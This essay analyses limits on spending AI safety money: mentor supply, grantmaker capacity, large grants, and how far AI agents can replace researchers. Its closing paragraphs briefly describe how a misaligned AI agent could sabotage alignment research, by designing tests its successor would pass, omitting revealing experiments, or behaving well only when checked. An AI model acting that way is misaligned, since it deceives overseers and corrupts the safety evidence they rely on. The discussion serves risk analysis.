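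Even an accurate figure would not show how many researchers MATS had added to the field, because some of its fellows would have found safety jobs anyway. MATS staff wrote in 2024 that they found it more reliable to pick applicants who were already 90 per cent of the way there than to train even a fast learner from scratch. Other fellowships, especially short or remote ones, may keep fewer of their fellows in the field than MATS does.

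If 80 per cent of 2,000 fellows got full-time jobs in technical research, 1,600 newcomers would join a field in which McAleese counted about 600 technical researchers. At three juniors per supervisor, they would need more than 530 supervisors with no other juniors, so nearly everyone already in the field would have to supervise. The number of people is probably lower, because some take more than one fellowship, but many fellows will still have to leave or work with very little supervision.

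### A model of training

A simple model shows how fast the number of senior researchers could grow. Each senior researcher supervises m juniors at a time. After T years, a share q of those juniors become senior, and the rest leave or remain junior without taking up a training place. Each year a share a of senior researchers leave the field. One senior researcher then produces mq/T new ones a year on average, so

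yearly growth = mq/T − a

Suppose, for illustration, that each senior researcher supervises three juniors, 30 per cent of juniors become senior after four years, and 5 per cent of senior researchers leave each year. Training then increases the number of senior researchers by 3 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.225, or 22.5 per cent, a year. Subtracting the 5 per cent who leave gives growth of 17.5 per cent a year, which doubles the number in about four years.

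| Change to the example | Yearly growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 4.3 |
| Six juniors each, with the same success rate | 40% | 2.1 |
| Six juniors each, with half the success rate | 17.5% | 4.3 |
| 40% of juniors become senior instead of 30% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Training takes three years instead of four | 25% | 3.1 |
| 10% of senior researchers leave each year instead of 5% | 12.5% | 5.9 |
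| Recruits from other fields add 5% a year | 22.5% | 3.4 |

If doubling the number of juniors halves their success rate, the field produces no more senior researchers than before but pays twice as many junior salaries. The rate could easily halve when a supervisor splits the same six hours a week among six people instead of three. The supervisor's own research might suffer too, which the model leaves out.

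The model also overestimates growth because it ignores the delay between starting and finishing training. Juniors who finish this year started four years ago, when the field had fewer senior researchers to take them on. Allowing for this delay reduces growth in the basic example to about 13 per cent a year, so the number of senior researchers doubles in about five and a half years.

The value of q is especially uncertain. Mentors assessed 56 fellows after MATS's winter 2023–24 programme. They thought 77 per cent could write a first-author paper for a leading conference, 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16 per cent could found a research organisation. Supervising others probably takes more skill than getting the job and less than founding an organisation, so 30 per cent is a plausible guess for q. But these were predictions about people MATS had selected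 carefully, so the share for ordinary juniors could be much lower.

If the number of senior researchers grew by 17.5 per cent a year, it would take about 18 years to match the roughly eighteenfold rise in philanthropic spending since 2023. At 40 per cent a year, it would still take more than eight years.

### Ways to speed up training

Research managers could let a senior researcher take on more juniors. They hold the weekly meetings, keep projects on schedule and notice when someone is stuck, so the senior researcher can spend her time discussing ideas. MATS gives every fellow a research manager. In a comment on the 2024 report, one of its contributors estimated that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety in 2026 that Amplifiers, the type that includes research managers, offered easy gains in building up the field.

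Hiring research managers is probably the quickest remedy, because they can learn project management outside alignment and don't have to be excellent researchers. Employers still find them particularly hard to hire, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. And a manager without much research taste can't teach it. If an organisation hires managers and doubles its number of junior researchers, but its senior researchers still have the same few hours for discussing ideas, q may fall even if every project runs smoothly.

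Experienced scientists from other fields could join the senior group without years of training as juniors. A physicist who has run a laboratory already knows how to supervise students and when to abandon a failing project, but would still have to learn which alignment questions matter. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought that even Iterators from outside the field could need six months or more of extra training, and that hiring Connectors from outside was nearly impossible because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it. The field was smaller then, and its methods were less familiar to other scientists.

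The field would need to recruit only a few established researchers from other subjects to grow faster. If it had 200 senior researchers, an illustrative figure, ten recruits a year would raise its annual growth from 17.5 to 22.5 per cent. But Myers's work on biomedical scientists suggests that established researchers may need years of funding before they change subject for good, so a short fellowship designed for recent graduates would not be enough.

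Longer placements might help juniors develop taste and help employers recognise it. Employers told Teichman that three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. About three quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months. OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs for nearly five months, from September 2026 to February 2027. But a fellow who stays longer takes up a place with a mentor that someone else could have used.

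Some employers wanted shorter trials instead. A four-week trial would let them see four or five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce little research. MATS has moved to three programmes a year, including a ten-week one in autumn 2026. Brief trials alone may identify good researchers without training them, but mentors can combine the two approaches by seeing many people briefly and then giving a year or more to the most promising.

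Better selection would raise q without using more of a supervisor's time, but it is difficult because an application gives little evidence of how someone chooses between research questions. In *MATS fellow selection*, information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. This is partly to be expected, since applicants with very low test scores were less likely to be admitted, and those rejected had no later ratings to compare. The analysis is also too poorly documented to settle much by itself, but it fits employers' preference for evidence from people who have worked with a candidate. Teichman reports an easy improvement that employers would welcome: a standard evaluation in which mentors rate each departing fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence.

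### Is the shortage partly self-made?

Some critics think that employers and fellowships turn away people who could do the work, then describe the result as a shortage, and there is evidence for this. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Those with thousands of applicants can spend very little time on each application, so good candidates can be rejected through bad luck. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, a more demanding process than they would have expected for a more senior job in another industry. Some employers say openly that they would rather leave a job unfilled than hire the wrong person.

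That preference can be reasonable when supervisors are scarce. Suppose a good junior adds three units of progress a year, while a poor one reduces progress by one unit by taking up a supervisor's time. If the only alternative is leaving the post empty, an employer should hire anyone with more than a one-in-four chance of being good. Waiting makes sense if a much better candidate is likely to apply next month. But after eight months, the employer has lost the two units a good junior would have produced, and the case for waiting longer is weak.

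Employers also have little reason to consider the future value of training. An organisation may spend four years teaching a junior researcher to choose good problems, only for an AI company to hire her once she has learned to. Organisations would therefore rather hire people who were trained elsewhere. That may be sensible for each of them, but as a result they train too few people overall.

Looser hiring would not produce many senior researchers next year, and q would fall if organisations admitted juniors whom nobody had time to supervise. So the criticism applies best where supervision is available, as in the fellowships with unfilled places and the large organisations held back by headcount limits. Elsewhere, a funder could pay organisations to keep a fixed number of long training posts, including the supervisor's time, and accept that many trainees will later work for someone else.

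## Grantmakers, managers and organisations as limits on spending

A funder that wants to pay for long training posts needs someone to choose the organisations, agree the terms and check that the trainees are learning. Very few people do this kind of work. Money for alignment research can therefore go unspent while able researchers look for jobs, because nobody has had time to judge their proposals or no organisation is ready to employ them.

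### Judging proposals and creating projects

Grantmakers distinguish passive grantmaking, in which they judge the proposals they receive, from active grantmaking, in which they decide what the field lacks and find somebody to start it. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes both from his two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team.

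If the made-up $1.2 million probe project arrived as a proposal, a grantmaker would read it, question the applicants, talk to people who had worked with them and consider what could go wrong. She might also improve it by suggesting that the applicants hire an engineer or budget more for computing, or by promising the second year's money only if the probes worked in the first. She would then write a recommendation and defend it to a senior colleague who had not studied the subject. Hazell thinks people underestimate this last step, since a grant that looks obviously good to a specialist may not look that way to a busy chief executive.

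Active grantmaking starts without an applicant. For example, a grantmaker might suspect that the field needs a public collection of models with planted faults. She asks researchers whether they would use one and whether anybody is already building it, then writes a plan. Next she has to find a founder willing to leave what is probably a good job. After weeks of talks, the candidate may say no or prove wrong for the project, and she has to look again. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving team leader wrote that active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals or renewing old grants. The team had closed an open call for proposals to free up time for it.

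Neither Hazell nor the team leader gives hours per grant, so these numbers are illustrative. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees, making introductions and hiring colleagues. If a grantmaker works 1,800 hours a year and does the same, she has 1,200 hours left for grants. If each grant takes 60 hours, including time spent on proposals she rejects, she can make 20 a year. If each new project takes 240 hours to create, she can manage five.

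### How many grantmakers there are

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs brought his total to between 70 and 90. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from August 2026, lists best guesses of staff numbers at 11 funders, totalling about 109. The counts are roughly compatible, because funders have hired since March and the bulletin's figures probably include people who don't investigate grants.

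The table shows how much money each grantmaker would have to place in a year.

| Grantmakers | Each one's share of $1 billion | Each one's share of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $33 million | $167 million |
| 45 | $22 million | $111 million |
| 60 | $17 million | $83 million |

If 45 grantmakers made 20 grants each, the average grant would have to be $1.1 million to spend $1 billion and about $5.6 million to spend $5 billion. Coefficient Giving's public grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, so spending $1 billion looks manageable, but spending $5 billion seems to require much larger grants or many more staff at funders.

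Some funders have far more money to give out per employee than others. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving has 70 staff for about $1 billion in 2026, or $14 million each, while the OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million. The OpenAI Foundation can hire from other funders, but that doesn't give the field more grantmakers. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said the OpenAI Foundation had hired away a colleague of his to lead its work on AI and disease. Hazell himself was leaving for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation.

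### Too few good projects or too few people to find them

At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Promising ideas for new organisations went unexplored for the same reason. The team leader expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that hiring one fewer person usually delayed the money by another year. Both were trying to recruit grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient Giving has often finished hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned, and it extended the May deadline because too few people had applied.

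Open Philanthropy's staff were reportedly making this complaint in 2023, before the current boom, and Zvi's hurried reviews for the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggest that other funders had the same problem.

Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at Open Philanthropy, gave seemingly contrary evidence in an online comment, written while he was preparing an open call for applications (apparently the 2025 one). He wrote that when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. In the same paragraph, he agreed that too little grantmaking capacity had held back the programme.

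A funder can be short of both ready projects and grantmakers, because a project that isn't ready takes more of a grantmaker's time. For example, there might be 100 worthwhile projects, of which ten are ready to fund and take 60 hours each, 30 need redesigning and take 120 hours each, and 60 have no founder and take 240 hours each. A search for excellent, ready projects would find only ten. But a funder whose five grantmakers had 6,000 hours between them would run out of time after handling the ten ready projects, the 30 redesigns and seven of the 60 projects without founders.

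Hazell also worked on governance and policy, while Favaloro was writing about technical research, which needs rarer skills. If nobody suitable would agree to lead the 60 missing projects, hiring more grantmakers would only add to the time spent looking for leaders. Hazell's account is convincing about the proposals he saw waiting, but it is weaker evidence about projects that don't exist yet.

A commenter named Scott, who has sometimes helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, did not see why funders had to wait to spend their money. He named five established groups, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He argued that if the fund's temporary recommenders could find such opportunities in a month or two, Coefficient Giving should be able to as well.

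The team leader answered that good groups can remain short of money for several reasons. Some want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet its standard. Some had received a grant recently, and staff could not reassess every grantee every few months. Others were waiting in the queue. The last two reasons reflect a shortage of staff time, which a funder could ease by agreeing in advance to pay more when a group meets certain targets. But even if Scott was right about all five groups, they would absorb $50 million, a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expects to give this year.

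### Larger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient Giving has found ways to spend more per grantmaker. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2024 figure alone is higher than the very rough estimate of $100 million a year for all philanthropic funders in 2023 and 2024, so total spending has probably risen less than eighteenfold since 2024. Most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

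Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation about the idea, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, holds a Fields Medal, so an unknown applicant might wait longer.

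Large grants save grantmakers time because a $50 million grant does not take 50 times as long to investigate as a $1 million grant. Shorter investigations also save time, but lead to more mistakes. Suppose a grantmaker who spends 60 hours on each grant makes 20 a year, of which 15 succeed. If she spends 30 hours on each, she makes 40, of which only 26 succeed. That is 11 more successes and nine more failures. The faster method is better if the money would otherwise have gone unspent and the failures only waste it. It is worse if the average failure does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as the average success does good, for instance by taking a senior researcher away from useful work.

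Larger grants make each mistaken judgement more expensive and favour groups with a track record over people with none. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the student project that became MATS was $250,000. A grantmaker expected to give out $111 million a year would have little reason to spend 60 hours on a grant that small. Recipients also have to find good uses for the money. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan bigger budgets, including higher salaries. If several of them compete for the same senior researchers, part of the extra money will go into pay.

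These changes have helped but have not removed the limit. Coefficient Giving committed as much in August 2026 as in the whole of 2025, yet in September it still named staff time as the main thing preventing it from doing more.

Funders can also use each other's grantmakers. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant fund. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the gift created no new selection process but let the fund pay for more of the projects it had already vetted. This works while a fund has good projects it can't afford. In global health, Coefficient Giving is trying to create more such funds. Its *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds" offers up to $10 million to develop a fund and $50 million or more to expand one, if the fund could eventually place at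 least $100 million. A similar scheme for AI safety would add grantmakers only if the people running the funds were not already grantmakers elsewhere.

### Who gets to become a grantmaker

Some of the shortage may come from how funders hire. Scott had heard from Hazell that funders needed fairly senior people, with perhaps six years' experience, and complained that urgent public appeals led thousands of unsuitable people to apply. The team leader disagreed, naming four colleagues who had joined during or soon after their studies and quickly directed a lot of money to grants. Another commenter noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. The team leader conceded that Coefficient Giving could hire only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers, so grantmaking has the same problem with supervision as research does.

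Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, argues that funders ask too much of both applicants and grantmakers. Applicants have to work out what the field needs, design a project and show that they can run it, and grantmakers have to judge all three at once. Someone who would run an auditing organisation very well may never get a grant because they can't say which audits matter most. Kim proposes that strategists choose the problems and designers write detailed plans, so that grantmakers only have to decide who can carry them out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and doesn't require the proposer to run the project.

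Kim is developing a course for grantmakers and wrote before Coefficient Giving announced its faster procedures, but her main point does not depend on speed. Her remedy would suit an auditing body or a shared computing service, which can be planned in advance, better than it would suit research. The person who chooses a research question usually has to keep changing it as results come in, and a director who only carries out someone else's plan may not know when to abandon it.

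### Founders, operations leaders and other generalists

Even with a plan, an organisation needs people to run it. About seven fellowships train people for work outside research, such as managing programmes, running operations or founding organisations. They expected around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 at the more than 20 fellowships for researchers. These are rough counts by people who run such programmes and want more of them. They also report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a generalist may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the basic requirements.

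Accountants and employment lawyers are easier to find than heads of research programmes, because they can do good work for an alignment nonprofit without having thought much about AI. A programme head has to know which teams would benefit from meeting, which delays matter and whether a promising newcomer should get a place. A junior researcher can show employers a paper, but somebody who has kept six projects on schedule has no obvious equivalent. Many capable organisers may therefore take research fellowships, which lead more clearly to jobs.

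Founders have to do even more. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about Project Tailwind, its call for founders, explains that they must hire, manage and raise money like any start-up founder, but without sales to show whether their work is succeeding. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for exceptional teams or proven organisations that want to expand. The early grants let founders test an idea before hiring 20 people to work on it. Coefficient Giving employs talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals to find candidates. But people still have to read the applications, and Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission and may stop accepting them if it gets too many.

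Some good ideas can be carried out by a new team inside an existing nonprofit, using its office, payroll and reputation. The same guidance invites applicants to propose such teams. A team of this kind doesn't need a founder, but it adds to the work of the nonprofit's managers.

### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was an attempt to build a big research organisation quickly. It went to Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory and related experiments. Resolution's director, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a smaller research nonprofit. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and the grant's announcement to early July.

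According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving therefore holds back almost a third of the grant until Resolution can show that it has a use for it. This lets Resolution expand without another long application if it hires well, and Coefficient Giving can spend the $52 million on something else if Resolution hires slowly. The base grant also includes a small budget for Resolution to fund outside research.

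The arrangement saves grantmakers a lot of time. The Alignment Project had about £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so its average grant was at most £450,000. At that size, $160 million would pay for roughly 280 grants, which would take 14 grantmakers a full year at the illustrative 60 hours each. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

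Tying money to hiring could encourage an organisation to lower its standards. Suppose Resolution could unlock $20 million by employing ten more researchers but had found only six good ones. It would be tempted to accept four weaker candidates, who would need supervision from the other six. A funder can reduce this risk by judging whom the organisation has hired as well as how many, but that again takes a grantmaker's time.

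Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. If the base grant lasted two years and staff averaged 45 over that time, the grant would come to about $1.2 million per person per year, three times the illustrative cost of $400,000. Resolution promises salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, but a large part of the money will probably go to computing power, since it plans to automate much of its research.

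By August Resolution had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. The organisation grew quickly, but it added fewer people to the field, because it had merged with Timaeus and many of its researchers already worked on alignment. The UK institute lost its chief scientist and others from the team that ran the Alignment Project. Berger said that government institutes have had trouble retaining staff, so the move may have kept some of them in the field. The researchers may also work better together, with more computing power and less time spent raising money.

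Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams already limits how much funders can spend, and that Resolution may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. It doesn't currently plan to hire or train researchers who need substantial mentoring, although it wants other organisations to create posts for them. After raising $160 million, it was still advertising for somebody to run its operations and raise about ten times as much again.

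### Would very large projects absorb the money?

Resolution's founders argue that some work has to be done on a large scale. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack strong security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of that security over many projects. Researchers in the same building can also combine partial results within days, while separate groups might compare notes twice a year. Funders also have reason to like large projects because a few grantmakers can place a lot of money in them.

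But a project that absorbs money doesn't necessarily add research. Ten organisations the size of Resolution would cost $1.6 billion and employ 600 people, about as many as McAleese counted in all technical AI safety research. Staffing them only with experienced alignment researchers would empty nearly every existing team. They would also need ten leaders who could each manage 60 people, when funders already struggle to find founders for much smaller groups. A bad decision by the director of a large organisation can also misdirect dozens of researchers at once, whereas separate small groups would at least make different mistakes. Resolution tries to limit this risk by giving its research directors a good deal of independence.

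Others have suggested projects on the scale of government programmes, such as a guaranteed income for everyone who works only on alignment, or a network of universities devoted to it. At an illustrative $150,000 a year each, a guaranteed income for 600 people would cost $90 million a year, and most of them already have salaries. The universities could spend billions and would eventually train new researchers, but they would need professors from the start and would take years to produce their first senior researchers.

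A very large project is therefore most useful where it brings in people from outside alignment or buys something other than researchers' time. The mathematicians' institute might bring in new people, if the mathematicians stay. A funder considering another $160 million grant could ask how many of the first 50 hires would have worked on alignment anyway. If 45 would have, the salaries will add only five people to the field, so most of the money should go towards computing power, security or training.

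## Buying computing power and AI labour instead of people

A funder who can't find enough researchers may be able to buy research from AI systems. Resolution plans to automate much of its work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports paying about $4 an hour for an AI agent that did alignment research and $150 an hour for human researchers. At $4 an hour, the illustrative $400,000 annual cost of one person's work would pay for 100,000 hours of AI labour, but the chips for the agent's experiments would cost extra. If agents could do everything that people do, the talent constraint would disappear.

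### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. AI labour can be both within a single project. In the probe project, an agent that writes and runs the training code substitutes for a junior researcher but complements the senior researcher. She can now try ten versions of an experiment in the time one used to take, so her choice of experiments matters more. The employers MATS interviewed similarly expected fewer juniors and more demand for people who can set a direction.

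The overall gain depends on how much of the work AI systems can take over. Suppose they take over a share f of a project, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and do that part s times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If agents take over 70 per cent of a 100-day project and work ten times as fast as people, their part takes seven days and the human part still takes 30. The project then takes 37 days, which is 2.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would still leave 30 days of human work, so the project could never be more than 3.3 times as fast.

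| Share automated | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

Money mostly buys speed, since a funder can run more AI agents at once. But if 70 per cent of a project is automated, speeding up that part 100 times instead of ten makes the whole project only about a fifth faster. With a tenfold speed-up, raising the automated share from 70 to 90 per cent nearly doubles the project's speed, but how much can be automated depends mainly on what AI developers achieve.

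Automation can deepen the shortage of researchers for a while. If each researcher can complete 3.3 times as many projects, hiring another capable researcher can add up to 3.3 times as much output as before. The value of that hire falls only when agents can also do the part of the work she was hired for.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. Researchers could get round the ceiling by choosing projects that suit agents, such as running 200 rough experiments instead of a single carefully designed one, if the rough results were just as useful. But AI labour also creates work for people, who have to check its output. If checking added ten days to the 100-day project, agents working ten times as fast as people would complete it only 2.1 times as fast, and infinitely fast agents only 2.5 times as fast.

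### Agents with a score to improve

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, which is a little over $22 an hour. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

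Chen and his co-authors tested more thoroughly whether agents' methods work outside the experiment that produced them. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, and assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the new model on several public tests and rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could see each other's results and kept working for up to 48 hours.

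Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The top method for each problem also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. The study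 did not test how the researchers would have done with the same chips and two days to experiment.

Another of its results matters more for the shortage of researchers. The team started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Expert guidance on methods therefore had no measurable benefit on these tasks. But people had still decided which ten problems mattered, found valid tests for them and built the system that ran the experiments.

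In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training. A model can also do well on these ten problems while failing in other ways. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits the qualification "well-characterized" from its title, but the results apply only to failures that people already know how to measure.

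### Agents with a question to answer

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

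Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, with only a few logistical fixes from humans. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

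The agents lacked research taste. Both started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had tried first, but gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised its research design, it added caveats instead of changing the design.

Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would not have fixed either paper. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them. But the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance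 either, in 15 rounds of revision.

### How much faster research teams have become

AI companies report a great deal of automation in their own research. In September Anthropic proposed several measures of it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude models studied the tasks and rated how automated they were. OpenAI has advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks in training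 a smaller model, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page technical report doesn't mention this.

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. Under Amdahl's law, if employees were 12 times as fast at a little over half of the work and no faster at the rest, the company would work about 1.9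 times as fast.

METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate is the best available from outside a company, but it is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models.

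The newest result comes from a randomised pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants each had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence than a poll, but it compares one model with another, on a task where performance can be measured by timing the script.

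All these figures come from work that makes AI systems more capable or their training more efficient. Alignment research may gain less from AI agents. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive, while researchers who improve capabilities get quicker feedback. If so, agents would speed up the development of dangerous systems more than the work on making them safe.

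### Checking what agents produce

Chen's agents could try 1,601 methods because a program scored them. If an expert had needed, say, two hours to judge each one, judging them all would have taken nearly two years of full-time work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as finding a bus in a photograph. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Most alignment results combine a crisp part with a fuzzy one, as in these examples.

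| Result | What a program can check | What needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that makes a model refuse harmful requests | Scores on hidden test questions | Whether the questions resemble what attackers will try |
| A probe for planted backdoors | How many of them it finds | Whether it would find misbehaviour that nobody planted |
| A mathematical proof written in formal language | Whether each step follows | Whether its assumptions are true of real AI systems |
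| A safety assessment of a new model | The result of each test | How much the results prove together, and what is missing |

Mistakes in research are also harder to spot than mistakes in software. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) compares 12 AI models on 64 tasks. With every requirement written down, the models completed an average of 89.1 per cent of the software tasks but only 49.0 per cent of the research tasks. When the instructions left out some requirements, the best models lost more of their score on research than on software. A program that breaks an unstated rule tends to fail visibly when someone runs it, but an experiment without a proper control group still runs normally, so someone has to notice the flaw from the records.

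Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train these systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human researcher would. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

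Agents that share training data may also repeat the same mistake across many studies. Suppose ten studies find a model safe and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. Buying another thousand studies from the same agents would not help, because they would probably rely on that assumption too.

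Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone notices that the safety assessment was wrong.

These problems arise even if the agents are doing their best. A misaligned agent could also sabotage the research deliberately. Many plans for automating alignment have each generation of AI systems help to show that the next is safe. If one generation pursued a hidden goal, it could design tests that its successor would pass, or leave out the experiment that would expose them both. It could also do excellent work whenever it expected someone to check, so a good track record would be weak evidence of honesty. Buying more of its labour would give it more chances to sabotage the research.

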